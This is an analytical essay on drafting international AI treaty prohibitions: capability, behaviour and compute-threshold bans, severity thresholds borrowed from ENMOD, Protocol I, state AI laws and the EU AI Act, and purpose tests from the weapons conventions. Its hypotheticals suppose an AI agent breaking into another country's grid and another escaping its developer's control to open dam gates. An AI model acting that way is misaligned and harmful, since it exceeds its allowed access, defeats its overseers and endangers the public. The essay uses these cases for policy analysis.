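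IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, would put the burden of proof on developers by requiring them to demonstrate to national authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. To establish a breach, a government would no longer have to prove that a model can help design a weapon, only that its developer went ahead without an accepted demonstration.

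### Behaviour

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a March 2025 article by members of an expert council, separates forbidden uses of AI by people from forbidden behaviours, which a system must avoid even if a user's request would require them. For example, an AI agent must not spy on people through their webcams, however reasonable its task. The sample red lines include bans on self-replication, breaking into computer systems and advising on weapons of mass destruction. IDAIS's red line on power-seeking, that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", also bans a behaviour.

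Behaviour bans suit loss of control because a violation does not require a human culprit. If the treaty banned break-ins, the Belmar incident would have been a violation from the moment the agent entered the network, whatever happened to the electricity afterwards. The same is true of the intrusion at Hugging Face in July, which investigators could prove from server logs without measuring any damage. Such a ban does not cover a dangerous model that has not done anything yet.

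Treaties bind states, not software, so Arden would have to promise to make its companies prevent break-ins. The drafters would have to decide whether a single break-in shows that Arden failed to do so.

Prohibitions are also hard to word. The World Economic Forum's contributors want a red line to be clear, obviously unacceptable and the same everywhere. They concede that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" falls short on clarity, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. Participants at the Athens Roundtable had similar trouble with "material" manipulation, and with how to prove that an AI system caused a particular person's psychological harm. Several objected that governments might never act on some harms if they waited for the quantifiable evidence that companies ask for.

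### Human activities

A treaty can prohibit conduct, as most law does. One proposal at the Athens Roundtable was to ban using AI to select or attack human targets without meaningful human control. Investigators know how to establish such conduct from documents, witnesses and equipment. They may still struggle to prove a breach of this ban, because the officer who approves each strike may be rubber-stamping the machine's choice, and participants thought that would always be hard to verify.

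Bans on particular uses do not cover accidents. Nobody used the agent to attack Belmar.

An activity ban can also apply much earlier, to research and development. Article I of MIRI's draft commits each party not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI". Scher and colleagues chose broad wording because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce a superintelligence, and somebody might build one by accident. They would check compliance partly through researcher interviews and whistleblower reports. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify, since an idea for a better training algorithm leaves little physical trace.

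### Computing power as a proxy

Training a large model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, so a limit on training is an indirect limit on capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their draft sets these limits:

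- Above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), it bans training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a party must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, training needs no approval.
- For further training of a model that existed before the treaty, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above the main limit. Developers had released many of them openly, so nobody could stop people using them, but governments could still prevent large modifications.

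The main limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Their draft would therefore confine larger clusters to declared facilities, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. Outside those facilities, sales records, power consumption or an informer might reveal a violation.

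They call all these numbers guesses. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for such a treaty, has another version of the draft, with a note that this version's limit is twice what the book called clearly safe.

A compute limit must also define how operations are counted. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), the forerunner of these drafts, also banned training above 10^24 FLOP, but counted 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher, so one text could allow a training run that the other bans. Miotti called the draft's thresholds "imperfect proxies" and added a separate ban, without a numerical threshold, on human-level AI and superintelligence.

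Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computation does not stop progress, because better data and algorithms keep making models more capable at the same scale. Most proposals therefore provide for regular revision of the limits. Finke also observes that accuracy and verifiability generally trade off in the conditions for relaxing an agreement, and the same is true of prohibitions. For example, MIRI's definition of superintelligence describes the feared danger closely but is almost impossible to check. Its training limit is fairly easy to check, though only loosely related to the danger.

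Scholefield and colleagues reviewed treaty proposals that would begin regulating at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. In their own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. Crossing it would trigger oversight, not a ban. The institutes would test the model during its development, and if they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. A state would break the treaty by allowing a training run above the threshold without audits or by ignoring a finding of unacceptable risk.

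This spares harmless large models, but whether a model poses an "unacceptable risk" then depends on evaluations. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of evaluations and quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that they cannot yet certify a system as safe.

### Three events under each kind of ban

Suppose a small group has trouble growing a pathogen, solves the problem with a freely available model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, and releases the pathogen, killing several hundred people. A second case is the Belmar blackout, assuming the company had trained its agent before the treaty took effect. In a third case, a laboratory secretly completes a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, keeps the model offline and harms nobody.

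| What the treaty bans | Pathogen release | Belmar blackout | Secret training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: "catastrophic harm" | Covered, if investigators can show that the model made a difference | Disputed, because of the number of deaths and the old switchgear | Not covered |
| Capability: able to help design weapons of mass destruction, or to carry out damaging cyberattacks alone (IDAIS) | Probably covered, though the group needed help with growing and the wording refers to "design" | Covered from the day the agent had the ability | Covered only if tests find such an ability |
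| Behaviour: breaking into computers, or advising on weapons of mass destruction (World Economic Forum) | Covered, if the model's answers count as advice | Covered once the agent entered the network | Not covered |
| Activity: using AI to carry out an attack | Covered, but only the group is at fault | Not covered, because nobody ordered an attack | Not covered |
| Activity: work that materially advances toward superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Not covered | Disputed, depending on what the test was for | Probably covered |
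| Proxy: new training above 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The training limit is the easiest of these bans to check, but it covers only the event in which nobody was hurt. This fits its purpose, which is to stop people before they have built something dangerous. But a government that relied on it alone would have no treaty claim over several hundred deaths. The capability ban covers the most events, provided that somebody runs the right tests in time.

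The longer drafts combine several kinds of ban, which can conflict. Article IV of MIRI's draft allows training below 10^22 FLOP without oversight. If a laboratory discovered a far better algorithm and used it in a run of that size to take a large step towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), Article I would seem to forbid the run. But Article I covers only activities that advance toward ASI "as described in this Agreement", and the laboratory's government would argue that Article IV describes those activities and permits the run. The draft's separate restrictions on research might resolve this, and its preamble, which refers to the deaths of all people, supports the stricter reading. It would be safer for the draft to state whether staying below the limits is a complete defence.

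### What national laws restrict

Negotiators often borrow from national law. Schwab and colleagues read the AI rules of the European Union and nineteen "middle powers", such as Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. The middle powers have influence over AI policy but no company that trains the most advanced models. The laws, guidance and bills contained 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI. Ninety prohibit a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. The classification has no separate category for behaviour. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans, and none of the 127 takes effect at a set capability threshold.

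The debate on red lines is mostly about capabilities, with developers expected to show before release that a model lacks the dangerous ones. National texts contain very little on the gravest subjects. Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capability. Their rules on loss of control have nothing in common that a treaty could copy. For example, India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, while the Australian state of New South Wales limits self-replication and calls for real-time kill switches.

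Legal habit is part of the explanation, since prohibitions are most common where criminal law or online safety rules already existed to include them. The choice of countries also matters, because a government with no frontier developer on its territory has more control over how people use a model than over how a foreign company builds it. The survey leaves out the United States and China, as well as all defence and national security rules, so it cannot show what the two main AI powers might accept. It does suggest that treaty articles on uses could draw on laws that many governments already have, whereas articles on capabilities would need new wording.

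### The objection that there is no clear trigger

Critics of red lines say that many of them lack a clear point that a company visibly crosses, after which governments take drastic action. They argue that the ability to hack or to self-replicate improves a little with each model, and no point on the way stands out. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *smokey this is not nam or already over the red line* adds that progress is uneven and comes from many small improvements, so a model can score very well on tests and still be far from posing an extreme danger. Athens Roundtable participants also said that any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary, because AI systems already help to train other AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop record, finds that existing threshold definitions are largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

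Events since 2024 support the critics. In June 2026, scientists at the latest dialogue warned that people with minimal technical skill would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). A treaty that had adopted the Beijing wording on cyberattacks might now forbid models already in use, without anyone being able to say when they first breached it.

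Defenders answer that other industries manage with arbitrary limits. As Scholefield and colleagues note, American nuclear regulators set a goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. That figure is arbitrary, but it is useful because everybody works to the same one. The comparison is only partly convincing, because engineers can estimate the risk to a reactor from the failure rates of its parts, and nobody has an equivalent method for an AI model.

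A better reply is to attach milder consequences to an uncertain line. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) analysed "tripwire capabilities", which would oblige a developer to adopt strong and possibly costly protections. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed policies of this type. A dispute over whether a model has reached a tripwire is then about safeguards, not about whether a state has broken a treaty. The treaty could also state the line in words and leave the tests to a technical body.

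Vagueness can also be a tactic. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie worked on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal to governments. Given political realities, Segerie came close to thinking that the text should not include concrete red lines, but agrees that they are the next step.

Some supporters of a treaty on superintelligence argue that governments don't need to agree on an exact line before they start talks. They point to nuclear diplomacy. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed rival plans with the same declared aim of preventing atomic weapons, and neither succeeded. Partial agreements followed, including a limited test ban in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and limits on missiles in 1972. They contrast this with the pandemic agreement that governments proposed in 2021. Governments never agreed on its purpose, and it ended up with few firm commitments. For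 AI, they argue, the shared aim would be that nobody builds an unsafe superintelligence.

This is a good argument for opening talks early, but the delegates would still have to agree on what "unsafe" means. It also omits what the nuclear treaties banned, which was mostly things that other governments could detect or count. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap those tests at 150 kilotons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their limit on training. AI negotiators who took the same approach would probably start with computing power, and would need separate articles to cover a pathogen release made possible by a small model.

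## Setting how severe the harm must be

An agreement that bans only very bad outcomes needs a severity threshold, the level of harm above which the prohibition applies. Harm has no single scale, since it includes deaths, financial losses, ruined land and lost time. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union could estimate the size of an underground nuclear test from seismic readings, so disputes over their 150-kiloton cap concerned a single number.

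In the mid-1970s, two groups of negotiators in Geneva were each deciding how severe environmental harm must be for a treaty to prohibit it, and they chose nearly the same words. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1976 (ENMOD) forbids states to manipulate natural processes as a weapon against another party if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Additional Protocol I of 1977 updated the Geneva Conventions on the law of war. Its Article 35 forbids methods of warfare intended or expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment. Article 55 repeats the standard and links it to the population's health and survival.

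### What "or" and "and" change

Damage crosses ENMOD's threshold if it meets any one of the three tests, but it crosses Protocol I's only if it meets all three, including the hardest. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also works on the law of war, treats this as a key difference between the two treaties.

The negotiators also gave similar words very different meanings. For ENMOD, they agreed that "widespread" means an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres, and that "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season. An effect is "severe" if it seriously or significantly disrupts or harms people's lives, natural or economic resources, or other assets. The negotiators of Protocol I adopted no such definitions, but in their records "long-term" means a decade or more, according to *A Sleeping Giant?*, Jarose's study of ENMOD's drafting history. Some delegates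 considered twenty or thirty years the minimum. According to the records, the ban would also not cover the battlefield destruction in France during the First World War.

Suppose an army burns 500 square kilometres of forest to harm its enemy, and the forest takes eight years to recover. The fire easily meets ENMOD's threshold but not Protocol I's, because eight years is less than a decade. A small change to Protocol I, either replacing "and" with "or" or measuring "long-term" in months, would make the fire meet its threshold too. Drafters who argue over the conjunction and leave the definitions for later may therefore leave the threshold largely undecided.

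The difference in wording was deliberate. Sweden and Australia had complained that the two texts overlapped. The American delegate replied that Protocol I protected the environment from every kind of weapon, while ENMOD stopped states from using the environment as a weapon, so it was appropriate for Protocol I to use "and" and ENMOD "or". These different purposes also help to explain why Protocol I requires more severe harm. Nearly every battle damages the environment, and a low threshold in Protocol I could have outlawed ordinary artillery. ENMOD restricted only a rare and mostly imaginary form of attack, so governments gave up little by accepting a low threshold. Jarose notes that even with the higher threshold, the United States, France and Israel do not accept that Protocol I's rule is customary law.

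Negotiators of AI agreements can expect the same tradeoff. They will face demands for a very high severity threshold if a ban covers accidents at every company, but the threshold could be much lower if the ban covers only deliberate attacks.

### Who wanted a threshold in ENMOD

The Soviet Union's first draft, in 1974, had no severity threshold. The wording of the threshold came from Washington. Kissinger described a disagreement between departments to President Nixon in a secret memorandum of August 1974, *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban all hostile use of environmental techniques. The Pentagon wanted to ban only uses with long-lasting, widespread or especially severe effects, which would leave armies free to make rain and move fog on the battlefield. The United States had used rainmaking in military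 operations in Southeast Asia from 1966 to 1972. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no restraints but could accept the Pentagon's version.

Officials struggled to say what the threshold would forbid. According to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting*, from later that month, Kissinger dismissed one explanation as "double-talk" and asked for examples. Robert Ingersoll of the State Department answered that the option would cover things such as tidal waves, which nobody could yet produce. Kissinger later warned President Ford that critics might accuse the United States of banning "everything except the things we know how to do and have done". He thought the military case for rainmaking was weak, but recommended the Pentagon's version because small-scale weather modification might be impossible to detect. Ford agreed, and the US State Department's *National Security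 Decision Memorandum 277* made this the American position. In August 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts that contained the threshold.

Other governments attacked it at once. The negotiating committee's 1976 report, which the United Nations published, records the arguments on each side:

- The American delegate argued that the phrase would prevent friction over trivial issues and claims that nobody could prove. India agreed about trivial complaints.
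- Argentina answered that the consultation procedure could deal with these, and that the phrase could legitimise everything below the line. Iran, Yugoslavia and, on balance, the Netherlands also preferred a total ban.
- Pakistan's delegate could not see why a treaty that already exempted peaceful uses should tolerate small hostile ones.
- Mexico rewrote the article as a permission: each party may use environmental techniques to destroy, damage or injure another party, provided that the effects are not widespread, long-lasting or severe.

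Mexico's version is slightly unfair, because other rules may still prohibit an act that one treaty leaves out. But it is a good test for any draft. An AI treaty with a threshold of 1,000 deaths would look very odd if its drafters had to state that it does not prohibit acts that kill fewer people.

The Geneva record gives only part of the reason for the phrase. The American delegate said there that rain-making might not be expected to cause effects on the specified scale, but did not say that the Pentagon wanted to keep it. Until the State Department published the internal papers in 2015, anyone relying on the public record would have thought the threshold was mainly meant to filter out trivial complaints, which was true but incomplete.

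### The understandings, and the clause that confined them

Britain, West Germany, Sweden, Japan and Italy wanted the three words defined. In April 1976 the American delegate, Joseph Martin, offered definitions, and the committee later adopted those for area and duration almost unchanged. But it lowered the threshold for "severe". Martin's definition required "very serious" disruption of the environment that caused "very serious" damage to persons or property. The final text requires only "serious or significant" disruption or harm, and includes harm to economic resources.

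The delegates then disagreed about where to put the definitions. Britain had suggested an annex, and West Germany would have liked to make the commentary an integral part of the convention. Brazil, which thought the definitions "definitely not satisfactory", wanted them only in the committee's report. The delegates put them in the report, as agreed understandings alongside the draft treaty. They knew how to make an attachment binding, because they gave the convention an annex on a committee of experts and declared it an integral part of the text. Pakistan complained that they had "relegated" the definitions to a document of unclear status.

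The status of the understandings is still unclear. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page from the UN disarmament office, describes them both as an integral part of ENMOD and as part of the negotiating record that the convention does not incorporate. A factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026), treats them as outside the convention. States have used them anyway. Argentina rejected the understandings on Articles I and II in 1976, but when it joined the treaty in 1987, it declared that it interpreted "widespread, long-lasting or severe" according to the agreed definitions (United Nations, *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, 1987).

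The final sentence of the understanding on severity says that the definitions apply only to ENMOD and do not affect the same or similar terms in any other agreement. It was probably included because the conference on Protocol I was still negotiating. Argentina had already pointed out that the phrases in the two treaties were practically identical. Without that sentence, a government could have argued that a "long-term" effect under Protocol I need only last about a season, or that a "long-lasting" one under ENMOD must last a decade.

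An AI treaty will need a similar sentence, because terms such as "serious incident" and "catastrophic risk" already have meanings in domestic law. The drafters should state whether they are borrowing those meanings or rejecting them.

Another understanding lists events that always count as severe enough, including earthquakes, tsunamis and an upset in the ecological balance of a region. A government that complained about an artificial tsunami would therefore not have to measure the flooded area. Unlisted events can also qualify, but they have to pass the ordinary test. Mr van der Zee, a Dutch delegate, looked for hostile acts that the treaty would still permit and found only minor ones, such as clearing fog or diverting a creek near a border.

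The list later helped to settle a dispute. In 1976 Martin told the British delegate that using herbicides to upset a region's ecological balance would have at least a "widespread" effect. In 1992 the parties relied on that one answer when they confirmed that ENMOD can cover herbicides. Some governments have tried to remove the threshold, but UNODA records that neither the original talks nor the review conferences reached a consensus to do so.

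### A further test in the Rome Statute

In 1998 the negotiators of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, took the phrase from Protocol I and kept the "and". Under Article 8, a commander commits a war crime by launching an attack knowing that it will cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. The damage must also be "clearly excessive" compared with the military advantage the commander expected.

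A prosecutor therefore has to prove all three kinds of severity and also that the harm was disproportionate to the expected advantage. An attack that poisoned a river basin for thirty years could fall outside this clause if the expected advantage was large enough. ENMOD has no such balancing test. If AI negotiators added one, perhaps by forbidding risks "clearly excessive in relation to the expected benefits", a developer could defend almost any experiment by promising a large enough benefit, such as a cure for cancer.

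### The numbers in AI laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, set numerical thresholds for harm. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which originally defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

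The amended act has the same definition of "catastrophic risk" as California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms. Older comparisons of the two are out of date. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still gives New York's figure as 100. It also mentions only deaths for both states, although serious injuries count too.

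The full definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has several conditions. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two results: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does one of three things:

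- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not count a fall in share value as damage. It also excludes risks from information that people could already get elsewhere in similar form, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

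In both states, developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and report serious events, but crossing the threshold does not make a model illegal. Legislators can accept a fairly low figure when it leads only to disclosure and reporting duties. A treaty that copied "more than 50 people" into a prohibition would attach a much more serious consequence to the same figure.

The European Union defines severity mainly in words rather than numbers. Under its AI Act of 2024, a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to even one person's death, serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act uses "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. These dangers must have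 a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and those effects must be able to spread at scale. The definition of systemic risk sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses.

The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice makes these terms easier to apply. Developers who sign it must always assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must make a first report within two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

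### One flood under each threshold

Suppose an agent built on a frontier model escapes its developer's control in Arden and opens the gates of several dams in Belmar. The flood covers 600 square kilometres of one region, drowns forty people and causes $3 billion in damage. Nobody else is badly hurt. Restoring the region's clean water and roads takes two months. Suppose also that the flood meets every other condition of each rule, including ENMOD's requirement of hostile use, so that the rules can be compared on severity alone.

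| Threshold | 40 deaths | $3 billion of damage | Two months, one region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENMOD | Enough, as harm to human life | Enough, as harm to economic resources | Area is enough; two months is arguable | Above |
| Protocol I | Not one of the three tests | Counts only as damage to nature | Far too short | Below |
| Rome Statute, environmental clause | Not one of the three tests | Counts only as damage to nature | Far too short | Below |
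| RAISE Act before amendment | Too few (100 needed) | Enough, if it is damage to property | Does not count | Above, on money alone |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Too few (more than 50 needed) | Enough, if it is damage to property | Does not count | Above, on money alone |
| EU, serious incident | Enough | Enough, as serious harm to property | Doubtful, because the region recovers | Above |
| EU, systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Depends on whether such effects can spread at scale | Disputed |

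Forty deaths by drowning do not affect the result under Protocol I's environmental articles. They might still count under the Rome Statute, which lists civilian losses as a separate ground in the same clause as environmental damage.

The American result depends on how much of the $3 billion is property damage. If the water destroyed $700 million of property and the rest was lost trade, the developer's lawyers would argue that the flood fell below both limits. Eleven serious injuries would then put the flood above the casualty limit, because the dead and injured would number 51.

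### Numbers or words

A numerical threshold makes clear cases easier to settle. A pandemic with 10,000 deaths undeniably exceeds "more than 50 people", but a lawyer could still dispute whether it was "catastrophic". The figures are arbitrary, however. New York moved from 100 people to 50 within months, and no new evidence about AI required either figure. A legislature can correct such a choice quickly, but treaty parties have to agree on an amendment and then ratify it.

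A monetary threshold also falls in real terms every year because of inflation. A billion dollars in 1976 bought what more than five billion buys now. A fixed sum protects rich countries better than poor ones, since an attack could close every hospital in a small state without destroying $1 billion of property. ENMOD's drafters avoided both problems by measuring area and time. They also wrote "on the scale of" several hundred square kilometres, which gives an order of magnitude, so a case does not depend on a small difference in area.

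Argentina and Mexico feared that a threshold would encourage states to operate just below it. An AI developer is unlikely to aim for a death toll just below the limit. It is more likely to exploit the threshold after the event, by dividing one failure into several incidents, delaying its valuation of the damage or disputing which injuries were serious. A state can also exploit a threshold by setting it above whatever its own side already does, as the Pentagon showed. AI negotiators should ask which of each delegation's current activities fall just below the number it proposes.

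A numerical threshold also makes causation harder to prove, because a single death can decide whether the threshold is met. Suppose statisticians compare hospital records with those from a normal month and estimate that a blackout caused between 38 and 61 deaths. That estimate clearly shows "serious harm to human life", but it doesn't establish whether the blackout caused "more than 50" deaths. The phrase "materially contribute" helps when a model was one cause among several, but it doesn't establish how many of the deaths a court should count.

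Harm that accumulates slowly can fall outside a numerical threshold. If criminals use one model for 100,000 small thefts worth $2 billion together, the total exceeds the American figure, but the thefts are hardly "a single incident". ENMOD's negotiators considered this problem, and Martin explained that "widespread" could cover the cumulative result of operations over months or years, if the whole area suffered the damage at about the same time. Drafters of an AI treaty could include a similar rule for repeated acts that share a model, a method or an operator.

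None of these repairs helps if the harm is so large that nobody can enforce the treaty afterwards. ENMOD refers to techniques "having" the specified effects. The Netherlands, Sweden and Japan wanted wording that also covered effects a state could expect, but Canada thought this might narrow the ban, and "having" stayed. Jarose concludes that ENMOD covers only damage that actually occurs. The record is less clear, because the American delegate said the ban also covered uses that could reasonably have been expected to cause such effects. Protocol I explicitly covers expected effects, with the words "intended, or may be expected". The two American states also cover expected harm, by regulating a "foreseeable and material risk".

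This wording lets a government act in time, but it loses most of the number's precision. An official must decide how likely a model is to kill more than 50 people, and neither state gives a probability at which a risk becomes "material". For a ban that has to apply before any harm occurs, a list like the one in ENMOD's understandings is probably more useful than a number of deaths. The parties could agree, for instance, that releasing a pathogen able to cause a pandemic and a model copying itself beyond its developer's control always count as severe enough.

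Numerical thresholds are better suited to duties that begin after an event, and they can be set much lower for those duties. In New York, a loss of control that injures one person is a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in immediate danger. A treaty could likewise require governments to notify each other about a single injury but allow a finding of breach only for far greater harm. Arden would then have had to warn Belmar about the escaped agent even if the two governments never agreed on what "catastrophic" means.

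## Banning a purpose while allowing peaceful and defensive use

A threshold based on the severity of harm cannot distinguish a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory, since both may keep the same microbe. AI negotiators face the same difficulty with a model that can help either a doctor or a poisoner. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 address this difficulty for microbes and chemicals by prohibiting them according to their intended purpose. Arms control lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

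### The two texts, clause by clause

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, make, obtain or keep two classes of items. The phrase "in any circumstances" allows no exception for wartime. The first class is microbes, other biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", so it includes synthetic viruses as well as natural ones.

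The ban covers these agents only when they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. A government can break it by holding an agent that has no peaceful use, or by holding far too much of one that does. A few vials of anthrax bacteria are enough to test a vaccine, so a government would struggle to justify several tonnes. Under an earlier draft, the test was whether the agents were "designed for" peaceful purposes. "Justification" is probably the better test, because a government can describe its intentions however it likes, but outsiders can compare its justification with the size of its stock.

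The second class is weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. This part of the ban has no exception for peaceful purposes.

The chemical treaty works the other way round. Article II counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided that the types and quantities fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is one that can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals through its action on life processes. Chlorine qualifies, so a waterworks may keep it only because of the exception. The text published by the OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, permits four kinds of purpose:

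- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protective ones, meaning those "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military ones that do not depend on using a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare;
- "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

India's national authority for the convention explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that the condition on types and quantities is an objective element, which protects against abuse of the element of intent. Inspectors can check how much of a chemical is stored in a warehouse even when they cannot observe what the military intends to do with it.

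### Why a list of gases failed in 1925

In 1925, diplomats at a League of Nations conference on the arms trade struggled to separate poison gas from ordinary chemicals. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) reconstructs the conference from its records. The American delegate, Theodore Burton, wanted to ban exports of poison gas and acknowledged that somebody would have to find the "dividing-line" between gases for war and gases for industry. The delegates had solved a similar problem for hunting guns by sorting weapons into lists. They soon realized that lists would not work for chemicals, because so many chemicals had industrial uses and chemists kept discovering more.

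The American proposal defined the banned gases by their purpose from the start. Burton's first draft, read out on May 7, banned the export of gases "intended or designed for use" in operations of war. A revision later that month covered only gases "exclusively designed or intended" for such use, and "exclusively" would have exempted almost any gas that factories also used. The conference's military committee still reported that a trade ban would be hard to apply, because it was "practically impossible to discriminate" between the products of industry or medicine and those of chemical warfare. Hungary, which a peace treaty had forbidden to possess chemical weapons, asked for an exception for means of defence against gas. Other delegates objected that a trade ban would leave only countries with a chemical industry able to arm themselves with gas. The conference dropped the trade ban and adopted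 the Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but lets states make and keep them.

A disarmament conference in the early 1930s got closer to the modern wording. Article 48 of a draft printed by the League of Nations (1933) banned the use of any harmful substance "for the purpose of injuring an adversary". The conference never produced a treaty, but the two later conventions applied a purpose test to possession as well. *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention*, a 1994 editorial in a bulletin edited by Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson, explains that the advantage of the test is that it covers undiscovered chemicals and protects the legitimate uses of known ones.

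According to *Agenda Item 10 Articles I-II*, a summary of the debate at the Biological Weapons Convention's Fourth Review Conference in 1996, a few participants wanted clearer definitions in Article I. Others answered that its "descriptive, non-exhaustive approach" had served the world well.

### "Other gases" and tear gas

The Geneva Protocol has no purpose test. The English version, reproduced in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". The French version, which is also authentic, has *similaires* ("similar") instead of "other". Tear gas is certainly an "other" gas, but governments argued for decades about whether it is "similar" to gases that suffocate or poison.

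The phrase "other gases" in the Geneva Protocol came from the Treaty of Versailles. *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (Buergenthal, 1970) traces it to an English draft of 1919 that said "similar gases". A drafting committee changed "similar" to "other", with no sign that it meant to change the meaning. The American scholar George Bunn took this as support for a narrow reading. Buergenthal replied that even "similar" had a broad meaning in the original sentence, because the sentence also forbade any liquid and any material "capable of use in war". He added that the French *gaz toxiques* already covers every chemical used for its toxic effect, including tear gas.

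Britain at first read the Protocol broadly. In 1930 a minister, Hugh Dalton, told Parliament that it prohibited tear gases but not smoke screens, according to *Poison Gas* in Hansard, the official report of parliamentary debates. That November Britain asked the other governments preparing the disarmament conference for their views. Eleven agreed, including France, Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union, according to *The Position of Various Nations During the Interwar Period* (1969), a memorandum in Meselson's papers. Only the United States, which had not ratified the Protocol, wanted further study. In 1933 even the American delegate said there was "no question" of using tear gas in war, though his country would find it difficult to give up police use of it.

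The agreement did not last. In 1966, after American forces used tear gas in Vietnam, Hungary accused the United States at the UN of violating the Protocol, and the United States replied that the text did not apply to nontoxic gases, according to NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*. In 1969 the General Assembly endorsed the broad reading by 80 votes to 3, but 36 states abstained, and most NATO members either abstained or voted against it.

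Britain then changed its position on CS, a modern tear gas. Ministers said that CS was less toxic than the screening smokes that Britain had treated as lawful in 1930. In a House of Lords debate, both sides relied on the 1930 consultation (Hansard, 1970). The minister, Lord Chalfont, had pointed out that the response to it was not unanimous. Baroness Birk replied that every government that spoke, except the American one, had agreed with Britain, and that nothing showed the silent ones disagreed. She also noted that chemists had first made CS in 1928, two years before Dalton's statement, which made it hard to present CS as new. Lord Chalfont answered that states were entitled to interpret the treaties they had signed.

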